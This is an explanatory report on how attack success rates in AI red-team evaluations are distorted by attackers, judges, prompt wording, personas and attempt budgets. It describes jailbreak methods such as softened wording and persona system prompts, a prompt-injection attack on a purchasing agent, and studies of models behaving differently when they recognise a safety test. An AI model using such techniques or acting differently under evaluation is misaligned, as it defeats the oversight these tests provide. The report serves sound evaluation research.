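# Construct-irrelevant variance in AI red-team evaluations: when a score reflects the attacker or the judge rather than the model

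## What a red-team score is meant to measure, and what else can move it

Red teaming, in AI, means testing a model by trying to make it behave in ways its developer forbids. Much of the published work concerns large language models, which developers train to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or with building a weapon. The red team rewrites such requests to try to make the model comply. The model under attack is called the target model. The attacker is the person or program that writes the attacks, and a human attacker is also called a tester.

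Teams used to red-team AI models mainly to collect examples of failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe how red teaming is increasingly used to produce numbers, often an attack success rate (ASR). An ASR is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that count as successful. Developers and researchers then use ASRs to argue that one model is safer than another, that a new safeguard worked, or that one attack method works better than others.

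An attack success rate (ASR) depends on how robust the model is, but also on how the attackers worded their requests, how many tries they had, how good they were and who judged the answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is always a joint property of the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the sampling protocol and the threat model (a statement of which attackers, goals, resources and success criterion the evaluation is about). A change in any of the other four can therefore change the rate even if the model stays the same.

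### From base prompt to percentage

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has documented one such score from start to finish. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

Testing starts with a base prompt, the plain harmful request before any attack method rewrites it. The team used 264 of these, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy, drawn from a public pool of about 12,000. It tested the prompts on twelve models, kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two, and then favoured those that most models handled safely. Two reviewers picked the final set from the 75 best candidates per hazard, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to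 rewrite. So even the failure rate without an attack depends on how the team selected the prompts.

An attack then rewrites the base prompt. The benchmark has twelve attack methods, such as role-play, taken from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The attacker here is a fixed procedure that sends one message, without adapting to the reply. The target model responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a rule, a classifier or a language model. Here it is an ensemble of language models, calibrated on human labels, that applies a written standard. The final step is to average the yes-or-no verdicts.

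Across all models and attacks, 11.08% of responses to the plain base prompts were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of responses under attack. The second figure is an ASR with attempts as the denominator. MLCommons calls the difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap. Comparing the two figures is sensible because both use the same goals and the same judge.

Three of the five larger models, however, gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations. The models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or they may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of its content. The judge or the models' text sampling may also have behaved differently on the two sets. A negative gap is compatible with all of these explanations, though a reader of the benchmark would naturally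 take it to mean that the models are robust.

### Constructs and the two threats to validity

Educational testing has had terms for this problem for decades. A construct is the property a score is supposed to measure, such as mathematical knowledge, anxiety or, in red-teaming, a model's robustness under a stated threat model. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so people add up the answers they observe and interpret the total.

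Validity concerns that interpretation. The standard reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, and it warns against speaking of "the validity of the test" without saying which interpretation is meant. *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article by the psychologist Samuel Messick, had already taken this view and named two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when a test is too broad, so that scores differ between test takers for reasons unrelated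 to the construct.

Two pupils know the same mathematics, but one is still learning English. They sit a test of ten bare calculations and ten long word problems. Both get all the calculations right, but the fluent reader gets nine of the word problems right and the other pupil gets four. This five-mark gap comes from a difference in reading rather than luck, so it would probably recur if they sat the test again, but it is scored as a difference in mathematics. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty, which makes the affected pupils' scores invalidly low.

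Construct-irrelevant easiness makes a mark invalidly high. This would happen to a third pupil who can't solve word problems in general but went through these particular ones with a tutor the week before, or who has noticed that the longest multiple-choice answer tends to be right. If the test contains no geometry, it also underrepresents school mathematics for all three pupils, however well the questions are worded.

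In a red-team evaluation, the model is the test-taker, and a lower ASR is a better score. Irrelevant difficulty raises the ASR of a model that is no weaker than its rivals. This happens when the attackers developed their methods on that particular model, or when the judge misclassifies its safe answers as compliance because of their style. Irrelevant easiness lowers the ASR of a model that is no stronger, for instance one whose training data included the benchmark's prompts. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret partly for that reason. Their benchmark also underrepresents the construct, since it leaves out multi-turn conversations, images, and models that use tools, and they had to drop one of its twelve attacks from the results because the judge could not handle it.

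Messick held that construct-irrelevant variance and construct underrepresentation both operate in every assessment. In red teaming, reducing one can increase the other. Sending every model the same fixed list of attacks removes differences in attacker skill from the comparison, but it also excludes attackers who read a refusal and think of a better attack, and they are arguably the ones that matter.

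### The notation, and two conditions for comparing scores

Chouldechova and colleagues define these ideas formally. $L$ is the target model and $P$ is a base prompt. An attack $\tau$ turns $P$ into $\tau(P)$, and the model's response is $L(\tau(P))$. Their threat model has three parts, $(s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$, and the evaluator has only a practical stand-in for each.

| What the claim is about | What the evaluator has |
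|---|---|
| $\mathcal{D}$, the goal distribution: the whole population of harmful requests of interest | $D$, the particular base prompts in the test |
| $s$, the ideal criterion: a perfectly applied definition of success | $J$, the actual judge |
| $\mathcal{C}$, the conditions: the attacker's constraints, resources and information | the attack runs that someone carried out |
| $\alpha$, the true success probability | the ASR |

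The quantity $\alpha$ is the estimand, the exact thing that a reported score is an estimate of. For one attack per goal and one response per attack,

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P));\,P) = 1\,\big],$$

which is the probability that a goal drawn at random from the population ends in a real success. The ASR is the average verdict over the $n$ base prompts actually in the test:

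$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i).$$

One expression uses a sample of prompts and $J$ where the other uses the population of prompts and $s$. If the attacker has several tries at each goal, both expressions must also include a rule for combining the tries, and $\alpha$ depends on which rule is used.

$s$ can be precise and still be a poor definition. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, and the resulting ASR would accurately measure something unrelated to safety. They therefore distinguish a conceptual gap between safety and the chosen definition of it from measurement error between that definition and the score.

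To show what a comparison requires, they imagine a team that tests a new jailbreak, T, and an older one, C, on the same model and gets attack success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. Saying that the judge counted more successes for T simply describes what happened. Saying that T would also succeed more often on other requests of the same kind is an inference from a sample to a population. Calling T the *better* attack is an evaluation, and it needs a further argument that "better" should mean more likely to succeed on such requests.

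The first of their two conditions, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the estimands must be comparable. In their analogy, a clinical trial can't show that a new drug is better by comparing its two-year survival rate with the standard drug's three-year rate, however many patients it enrolls. Red-team studies do make this kind of comparison. One study they examine compared the best of 392 sampled responses with a single response from a competing method. A model's ASRs for two kinds of harm can also be incomparable if nobody has checked that the two sets of requests are equally hard to refuse.

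The second condition is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to be a valid measurement of its own estimand. This condition fails when the base prompts are not really harmful, so that complying with them breaks no rule, or when $J$ differs from $s$. Together, the two conditions are sufficient for a meaningful comparison.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that following the same procedure is neither enough for a fair comparison nor always necessary. If a developer trains a new version of its model on the benchmark, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in the two versions. A fair test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and in French, but it must use the same definition of toxic speech for both.

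### Irrelevant to which claim?

No list of construct-irrelevant factors can hold for every evaluation. Messick called the matter "a tricky and contentious issue" and gave school examples in which the same skill is irrelevant for one purpose and relevant for another. Undue reading demands contaminate a test of subject knowledge, but reading belongs in the score if the aim is only to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge. Likewise, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but a proper part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe.

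The same is true of attacker skill. Suppose evaluators claim that model A is more robust than model B, but beginners attacked A and specialists attacked B. The difference in ASR then reflects the attackers' skill as well as the models' robustness, so skill is a contaminant. If the evaluators instead give both models the same attackers, or equally skilled ones, the claim holds for attackers of that kind.

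If the claim is instead that the model resists experts who have a week to try, then skill and time are part of the construct. An evaluation that gave volunteers twenty minutes each would produce a low ASR, but this would be weak evidence for the claim because the evaluation underrepresents the construct. Holding skill constant doesn't help unless it is held at the level the claim specifies.

To test the claim that attack T beats attack C, a researcher compares the strength of the attacks and holds the target model, the number of tries and the judge fixed. The researcher wants a high ASR for T, but a high ASR doesn't make T a good instrument for comparing models. Kaur shows why with illustrative numbers. Two attacks might each succeed against 90% of unsafe models. If one also succeeds against 90% of safe models, its outcome gives no information about whether a model is safe. If the other succeeds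 against only 10% of safe models, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine.

Some red teaming involves no claim of this type. A team may only want to know whether a certain failure is possible, or to find failures nobody had thought of. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this work from their argument because it supplies existence proofs and doesn't attempt measurement. One reproducible success is enough, however skilled the tester was and however many attempts it took. The team still needs a sound definition of failure and a correct verdict on the example it found. But it can't divide its successes by its attempts and compare the result with another model's rate, because the testers looked wherever failures seemed likely.

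### Random, constant and differential error

For a comparison between models it also matters how an error spreads over them. Suppose the estimands are comparable, and write the score of model $m$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_m = \alpha_m + b + d_m + \varepsilon_m,$$

where $b$ is a bias that shifts every model's score equally, $d_m$ is a bias peculiar to model $m$, and $\varepsilon_m$ is random error that would come out differently on a repeat of the test. Subtracting one model's score from the other's gives

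$$\mathrm{ASR}_A - \mathrm{ASR}_B = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (d_A - d_B) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B).$$

The common bias $b$ has gone, and the other two errors remain.

More data reduces random error. At an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.40, the usual 95% margin is about 6 percentage points either way with 264 independent goals, and about 2 with 2,640. Strictly speaking, random error is not construct-irrelevant variance, which Messick defined as excess *reliable* variance, the kind that returns when the test is repeated.

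Suppose attacks succeed against model A with a true probability of 0.30 and against model B with 0.40, so A is more robust. A lenient judge who adds 0.10 to both scores raises them to 0.40 and 0.50 but leaves the difference between them correct. If instead the bias affects only A, adding 0.15 because the attackers had practised on it, the scores become 0.45 and 0.40 and the ranking flips. Collecting more data then makes the wrong ranking look better established. With 264 goals per model, the false gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance, but with 2,640 it is more than three and a half standard errors.

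Maple and colleagues report a probable case of such differential bias in their MLCommons benchmark. One of their attacks used the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts, and a compressed version of the same model was among the eight targets. The team had also used that version, along with two other models, to choose the attack settings that succeeded most. They accept that this may have inflated the model's measured gap. They calculate that leaving out the one affected attack, an eleventh of the data, could lower the model's unsafe rate $R$ under attack by at most $(1-R)/10$ and would not change its grade. For a rate of 20%, that is up to 8 points. The bound does not include the effect of tuning the other attacks partly on the same model, which is harder to work out.

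A bias shared by all models cancels in a comparison only when it adds the same amount to each score, and many biases don't. For example, a judge who misses one in five real successes for every model turns true rates of 0.50 and 0.30 into 0.40 and 0.24, which preserves the order but shrinks the gap from 20 points to 16. When the claim is about a single model, such as that its ASR is below 5%, nothing cancels and all of $b$ affects the conclusion.

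Confidence intervals usually cover only random error. Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results for individual hazards because any margin of error they could have reported would have covered sampling variation but not uncertainty from the judge. Few evaluators are as strict. An analyst can do better with a study design that estimates separate variance components for the model, the attacker, the judge and other sources, but a single ASR with an interval doesn't contain the information needed to separate them.

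A bias that is constant within one study is not constant across studies. Each study has its own judge, base prompts and number of tries, so each has its own $b$, and when a reader compares two studies, the difference in $b$ looks like a difference between models. When Maple and colleagues re-implemented published attacks for their benchmark, they could not always reproduce the ASRs in the original papers. Some papers had counted any response without an explicit refusal as a success, while others had required the response to fulfil the harmful request. The newer models may also have been harder to break, and a reader can't tell from the two percentages alone how much of the drop was due to that.

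## The wording of the requests and attacks

An attack success rate counts every compliant answer as a safety failure. This makes sense only if the base prompt requests something the model should refuse.

### Base prompts that are not harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues checked 160 base prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written to compare 17 jailbreak methods, ten for each of 16 categories. Chu's team took the categories from the usage policies of large providers such as Google and OpenAI. Even with no attack, the models in that comparison had attack success rates from 0.31 (Llama 2 7B Chat) to 0.52 (Vicuna 7B), and in some categories the rate was 0.8 or higher.

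Either the models were very unsafe or something was wrong with the prompts. One prompt in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult websites structure their paid subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues found no reasonable reading of the providers' policies under which answering these would be a violation.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten "political activities" prompts against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force when Chu's team ran its study. The policy forbade political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Complying would clearly violate the policy for only one prompt; seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of the prompts are questions about whether the model *can* do something, so a reply of "yes, tell me more" contains nothing forbidden.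 One prompt leaves out the word "political", and Llama 3 took it to be about marketing. Llama 3 refused the one prompt that clearly sought a violation. Chu's team had cited an attack success rate above 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category as evidence that jailbreaks defeat an explicit prohibition, a conclusion that Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading.

A little algebra shows how harmless prompts distort a score. Let $h$ be the share of base prompts that are truly harmful, $\alpha$ the true success probability on those, and $c$ the rate at which the model answers the harmless rest. If the judge counts every answer as a success, the expected score is

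$$\mathrm{ASR} = h\,\alpha + (1-h)\,c.$$

If $h = 0.7$, $\alpha = 0.10$ and $c = 0.95$, the score is 0.355, more than three times the true rate. If the developer halves $\alpha$ to 0.05, the score falls only to 0.32, so a large safety improvement looks like a small one. A competing model with the same $\alpha$ of 0.10 that needlessly refuses half of the harmless prompts scores 0.22, which makes it look much more robust when it is just less useful.

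Even truly harmful prompts can be a poor sample of what attackers write. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two public prompt sets that many later benchmarks build on. They found that the prompts are full of words that make bad intent obvious, and argue that real attackers would rarely be so open about it. They also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the set, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A margin of error calculated as if AdvBench contained 520 independent goals is therefore too narrow.

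When Golchin and Wetter rewrote the prompts without the telltale words, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from about 4% to 88% for AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% for HarmBench. The rewriting also moved requests from the real world into invented settings, which may explain some of the increase. An answer about an invented setting may also be less useful for the original goal, although their judge had to rate answers for practicality as well as safety.

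### The same request in other words

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. Karne prepared 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks at three levels of explicitness. The blunt version states the aim without softening it, the direct version states it plainly, and the indirect version only implies it. Two language models and two human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight Google model, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied.

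The model answered 12 of the blunt requests (1.9%), 71 of the direct ones (11.0%) and 340 of the indirect ones (52.6%). Allowing eight tries raises these figures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even unchanged base prompts succeed far more often over 100 responses than in one. But every version had the same number of tries, so the differences come from the wording.

An indirect request may simply be a milder one, which the model is right to answer. To test this, Karne had the answers graded against the original request instead of the softened one. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. For 297 of these (86%), two independent graders both found at least one answer harmful. The requests may simply have been milder in the other 47 cases, but that can't explain the overall result.

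A model that complies with indirectly worded requests is less robust than one that refuses all three versions, so a test should measure sensitivity to wording as part of the construct. But the score also depends on which version the evaluator chooses, which is irrelevant to the construct. If Karne had used only blunt requests, he would have reported 1.9% for the same model.

To make this precise, let $p_m(P, w)$ be the probability that model $m$ gives in to goal $P$ when the attacker words it as $w$. The estimand then needs a population $\mathcal{W}$ of wordings as well as a population $\mathcal{D}$ of goals:

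$$\alpha_m = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathcal{W}}\big[\,p_m(P, w)\,\big].$$

An evaluator who writes every prompt in one style $w_0$ estimates $\mathbb{E}_{P}[p_m(P, w_0)]$ instead. More prompts in the same style make the estimate of that quantity more precise, but they do not bring the quantity closer to $\alpha_m$.

After choosing the wordings, the evaluator has to decide how to combine their results. If Karne's three versions are averaged equally, the model answered 21.8% of the requests. If a request counts as answered when any version gets an answer, the model answered 356 of the 647, or 55.0%. The average suits a claim about users who word their requests without much thought. An attacker who can rephrase after a refusal will get closer to the higher figure.

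Filters placed in front of the model have the same problem. Karne also tested four text classifiers that flag harmful prompts, and all four flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. Of the 344 requests that the model answered only when the wording was softer, the classifiers let through between 153 and 321. An evaluator who tests the whole system with blunt requests would therefore overestimate how well both the model and the filter stop harmful requests.

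Most paraphrasing has a much smaller effect on average. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports a test of seven models on some 174,000 harmful variants of HarmBench requests in 60 languages, each using either a main template or a paraphrase of it. For six of the seven models, the pooled ASR was lower for the paraphrases. Depending on the model, paraphrases had a higher ASR than the main template in only 6 to 30 of the 60 languages. Paraphrasing raised the ASR on a different prompt set, WildGuard, so there is no general rule that rewording makes a request more effective. Karne's rewriting changed how openly the request states its aim, which an ordinary paraphrase may leave alone. A small average change can also result from large changes on individual requests that cancel out.

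### Language and persona

The language of an attack can matter as much as its phrasing. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports on an attack that gives a false claim to an AI purchasing agent. The attack succeeded in 81.1% of trials across ten languages, with rates of 100% in German, Spanish and Japanese, 80.6% in English and 44.4% in Russian. These percentages are consistent with 36 trials per language, which would give Russian a 95% interval of about 30% to 60%. Some of the shortfall in Russian may also come from the automatic scoring, which relies on an English word list and tends to miss successes in other languages. There is good evidence that success rates differ between languages, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

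Wording outside the attack can also change the result. Deployers usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that may assign it a role or a personality. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared attacks against seven open-weight models in their default state, then sent the same attack text to those models under five system prompts. Each prompt described a personality trait, such as extraversion, and none mentioned safety.

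With one attack, a conscientious persona raised the ASR on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. With another, the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as a philosophy tutor or a performance engineer. The default ASR was 14%, and the effects of these prompts ranged from a 10-percentage-point decrease to a 50-point increase. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact size of these effects may not carry over to current models.

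Personas can also change which model looks more robust. Under one of the attacks, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had nearly equal attack success rates by default, 88% and 90%. With an extraverted persona the rates were 80% and 38%, which makes Llama-3.1-8B look far more robust. With a conscientious persona they were 76% and 86%, which favors Llama-3-8B.

For one model and one attack, Park and colleagues also wrote ten paraphrases of each persona. They stress that the traits kept the same order, with openness giving the highest average ASR and agreeableness the lowest, and that trait identity accounted for about 74% of the variance. But a single wording was still unreliable. For all five traits, the original wording gave a lower ASR than the average of its paraphrases. The agreeable persona had an ASR of 6% in its original wording and 18.4% on average over the paraphrases. The default was 14%,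 so an evaluator with only the original wording would conclude that agreeableness makes the model safer, and one with the paraphrases would conclude the opposite. Every run used the same 50 requests and a temperature of zero, which removes randomness from the model's output, so neither chance nor a different choice of requests explains the discrepancy.

Whether any of this is construct-irrelevant depends again on the claim. A company that ships a product with one fixed system prompt should test with that prompt, and it can ignore how the model behaves under others. If thousands of deployers will configure the model for themselves, a claim about the model covers a population of system prompts, and the default is only one of them.

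### Disguised requests and comprehension

Some attacks disguise the request, for instance by encoding it, so that the model has to work out what it means. A model that can't do this will usually give a useless but harmless reply. If misunderstood requests never lead to unsafe answers, then

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{understands}).$$

Suppose model A understands 95% of the disguised requests and complies with 20% of those it understands. Its ASR is $0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.19$. Model B understands only 30% but complies with 50% of those, so its ASR is $0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.15$. B gets the lower, and therefore better, score even though it complies with the requests it understands two and a half times as often as A does.

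Comparing 0.15 with 0.19 is an error if the aim is to show that B has had better safety training or is more disposed to refuse harmful requests. B's weaker comprehension is construct-irrelevant easiness, since B avoids the attack the way a pupil might avoid a trick question by failing to notice the trick. The same two numbers are the right ones for showing that this particular disguise gets harmful answers out of B less often than out of A, because an attacker who has only this disguise will do worse against B.

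That second claim may not stay true for long. If the next version of B understands 95% of the requests and is no more cautious, its ASR will be $0.95 \times 0.50 = 0.475$. The developer would see the score more than triple and might look for a fault in the new safety training, even though the old model had the same weakness. Evaluators can roughly estimate comprehension by sending harmless requests in the same disguise and counting how many the model answers correctly. A judge that cannot read a disguised answer creates a similar problem in scoring.

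### The MLCommons benchmark with and without attacks

For the MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026, Maple and colleagues sent every model each base prompt both as written and with an attack applied. The Resilience Gap is the difference between the unsafe rates in the two conditions, and taking this difference can reduce the error from faulty base prompts. If a model answers a harmless prompt in both conditions and the judge wrongly counts both answers as unsafe, the two errors cancel.

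The gap is a poor measure of a model's overall safety. If attacks raise one model's unsafe rate from 2% to 12% and another's from 20% to 28%, the second model has the smaller gap but is much less safe under attack. Maple and colleagues therefore grade models on their unsafe rate, relative to a reference model, and use the gap to show how much of that rate the attacks produced.

Their results by hazard, pooled over the eight models, were:

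| Hazard | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe without attack (%) | Unsafe under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
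| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |
| All hazards | 7.57 | 11.08 | 18.65 |

The hazards differ by almost 19 points without attacks but by only 8 under attack. Maple and colleagues' explanation is that models nearly always refuse a plain request for help with violence, but fail to recognise it when an attack repackages it. Attacks can therefore remove the most refusals from the hazards that models refuse most often. This fits Karne's finding that softer wording gets answers to requests the model refuses when they are blunt. However, the range would also narrow if the judge wrongly flagged a similar share of disguised answers in every hazard.

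Maple and colleagues warn that the prompts are not a random sample of each hazard and that hazards with a high starting rate have less room to rise. The sample without attacks is also small. Each hazard has 192 responses (24 prompts on eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses. The gap for violent crimes is still too large for a few responses to explain. The negative gap for sexual content may well be chance, because it is smaller than the standard error of its starting rate, which is about 3 points even if all 192 responses are independent.

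The type of attack made a bigger difference. The mean unsafe rate was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks and 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format. Encoding tricks, direct instructions to override the rules, and small perturbations of the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly above the 11.08% for plain prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest that the rate for encodings may be low because models failed to decode the requests rather than because they refused them. If so, the comprehension problem affects the ranking of attacks as well as the ranking of models.

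The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points. Given the overall mean of 7.57 points, the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero. Only Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Maple and colleagues say their results can't show which of their explanations for the negative gaps is right.

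Misunderstanding seems the least likely general explanation, because it would probably protect the smaller models more than the larger ones. A learned habit of refusing whatever looks like a jailbreak fits better, since a model with that habit may refuse attacked prompts that it would have answered in plain form. The habit protects against the attacks on the list but gives less assurance about attacks in an unfamiliar style, and the model may also refuse harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. For this reason, Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores next to capability scores, and they may later test separately for refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak and those triggered by the hazard.

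### Wording that reveals a test

Language models may behave differently when a prompt looks like part of a safety test, much as people often do when they guess the purpose of a psychology experiment. The blunt, repetitive wording of many public prompt sets could plausibly reveal that they are tests. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark, the reasoning included a remark that the prompt was a test.

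Such percentages depend on what counts as a remark. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares two judges that scored the same reasoning under different rubrics. For Olmo3 Think, about 95% of the judges' disagreements were over passages in which the model discussed a persona or its task without mentioning evaluation. The more lenient judge gave these passages nearly the highest score.

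Feng and colleagues cite several studies, some from 2026, in which models refused more often when they recognised a test. This correlation alone doesn't show that recognition causes refusal, since a blatantly harmful prompt could cause both. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) describes a more direct comparison. The researchers took reasoning that contained a remark about being tested, either kept the remark or cut the text off before it, and let the model continue. Keeping a remark about a safety test raised refusals by 3.94 percentage points, while keeping one about a capabilities test raised them by 0.77 points, which was not statistically significant. Both figures include only continuations that didn't go on to mention testing, which could bias the estimates because the remark may affect which continuations mention it.

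Feng and colleagues identified the 5,000 neurons, or individual units of the network, whose activity differed most between the models' remarks about a test and the rest of their reasoning. They held each neuron at the level it usually had outside such remarks. The remarks then appeared in at most 1.4% of runs, and the model QwQ-32B also refused less. But refusals fell even in runs where the model had made no remark, and the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. About half of the drop occurred because these neurons contribute directly to refusal. Earlier experiments had raised or lowered test recognition and found that refusals rose or fell with it. This result makes those experiments harder to interpret, because the researchers may have been adjusting refusal itself.

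Current evidence suggests that explicit recognition of a safety test has a modest effect. If a model remarks on the test in half of its runs, and its refusal rate is about 4 points higher in those runs as a result, the benchmark understates its ASR by about 2 points. By comparison, Karne's change of wording changed compliance by 50 points. The 2-point estimate leaves out unstated recognition, which could add to the effect and which an evaluator can't find by reading the model's reasoning.

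Even a small effect can bias a comparison if some models recognise tests more often than others. Feng and colleagues found such a difference between versions of one model. OLMo 3 remarked on being tested about as often after the second stage of post-training as after the first, but substantially more often after the third, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If the final version refuses more on a safety benchmark, some of the improvement may be a reaction to the test that would not occur with real users.

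## The number of attempts and the rule for counting success

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The attempt budget is the number of tries, turns or samples allowed for each goal. To isolate its effect on the ASR, we assume a perfect judge throughout, so every counted success is real.

### From one attempt to many

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. Let $p(P)$ be the probability that one attempt at goal $P$ succeeds. The single-attempt ASR estimates the average of these probabilities over the goals:

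$$\alpha_1 = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,p(P)\,\big].$$

The any-of-$K$ ASR counts a goal as achieved if at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Averaged over goals, the estimand is

$$\alpha_K = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,1-(1-p(P))^K\,\big].$$

An attack that succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$ on each attempt has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$ of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

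It is fair to assume that attempts are independent when the evaluator sends the same prompt repeatedly, but not when the attacker reads each refusal and adapts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicates, independently drawn variants and adaptive attacks give different success curves as the number of attempts grows. Each curve therefore reflects both the model and the way the attacks were generated.

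### Why the single-attempt rate is not enough

Suppose that every goal has $p = 0.10$ against model A, while against model B 10% of goals always succeed and the rest never do. Both models have a single-attempt ASR of 0.10. With ten attempts, A's ASR rises to $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$ and B's stays at 0.10. If 12% of goals always succeeded against B instead of 10%, B would look worse than A with one attempt but better with two or more. With two attempts, B's ASR would be 0.12 and A's would be 0.19.

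A and B are the two extremes. For independent attempts,

$$\alpha_1 \;\le\; \alpha_K \;\le\; 1-(1-\alpha_1)^K.$$

The upper limit applies when all goals are equally hard, and the lower one when each goal either always or never succeeds.

Real results tend to fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If all goals had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The shortfall at 100 suggests that some goals were much harder than others, though similarity between attempts could also have caused it.

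### Unequal budgets in published comparisons

The figure of 392 attempts comes from a study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues examine in detail. Huang's team proposed an attack that varies the model's text-generation settings without changing the prompt. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for a competing attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt.

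Huang's team tested their own method by drawing eight responses under each of 49 settings, having a scoring model pick the most promising of the 392, and judging that one. They optimised the rival attack's string over 500 steps but sampled only one response, using the final string. A rival with an attack success rate of 0.31 on a single attempt could have a rate anywhere between 0.31 and almost 1 if success on any of 392 attempts counted, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given the rival 392 tries too, using the strings from its intermediate steps.

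Huang's team had also concluded that some generation settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 100 base prompts on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and drew 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The single-attempt ASR stayed near 0.2 under most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, where the output is most random, but the any-of-49 ASR rose steadily as the settings became more random.

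This happened because more randomness lowered the probability of success for many prompts but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the rest never do, so the ASR is 0.20 for any number of attempts. At a higher temperature, 16 always succeed, 40 succeed a tenth of the time and 44 never do. The single-attempt ASR is still 0.20, but the any-of-49 ASR rises to 0.56.

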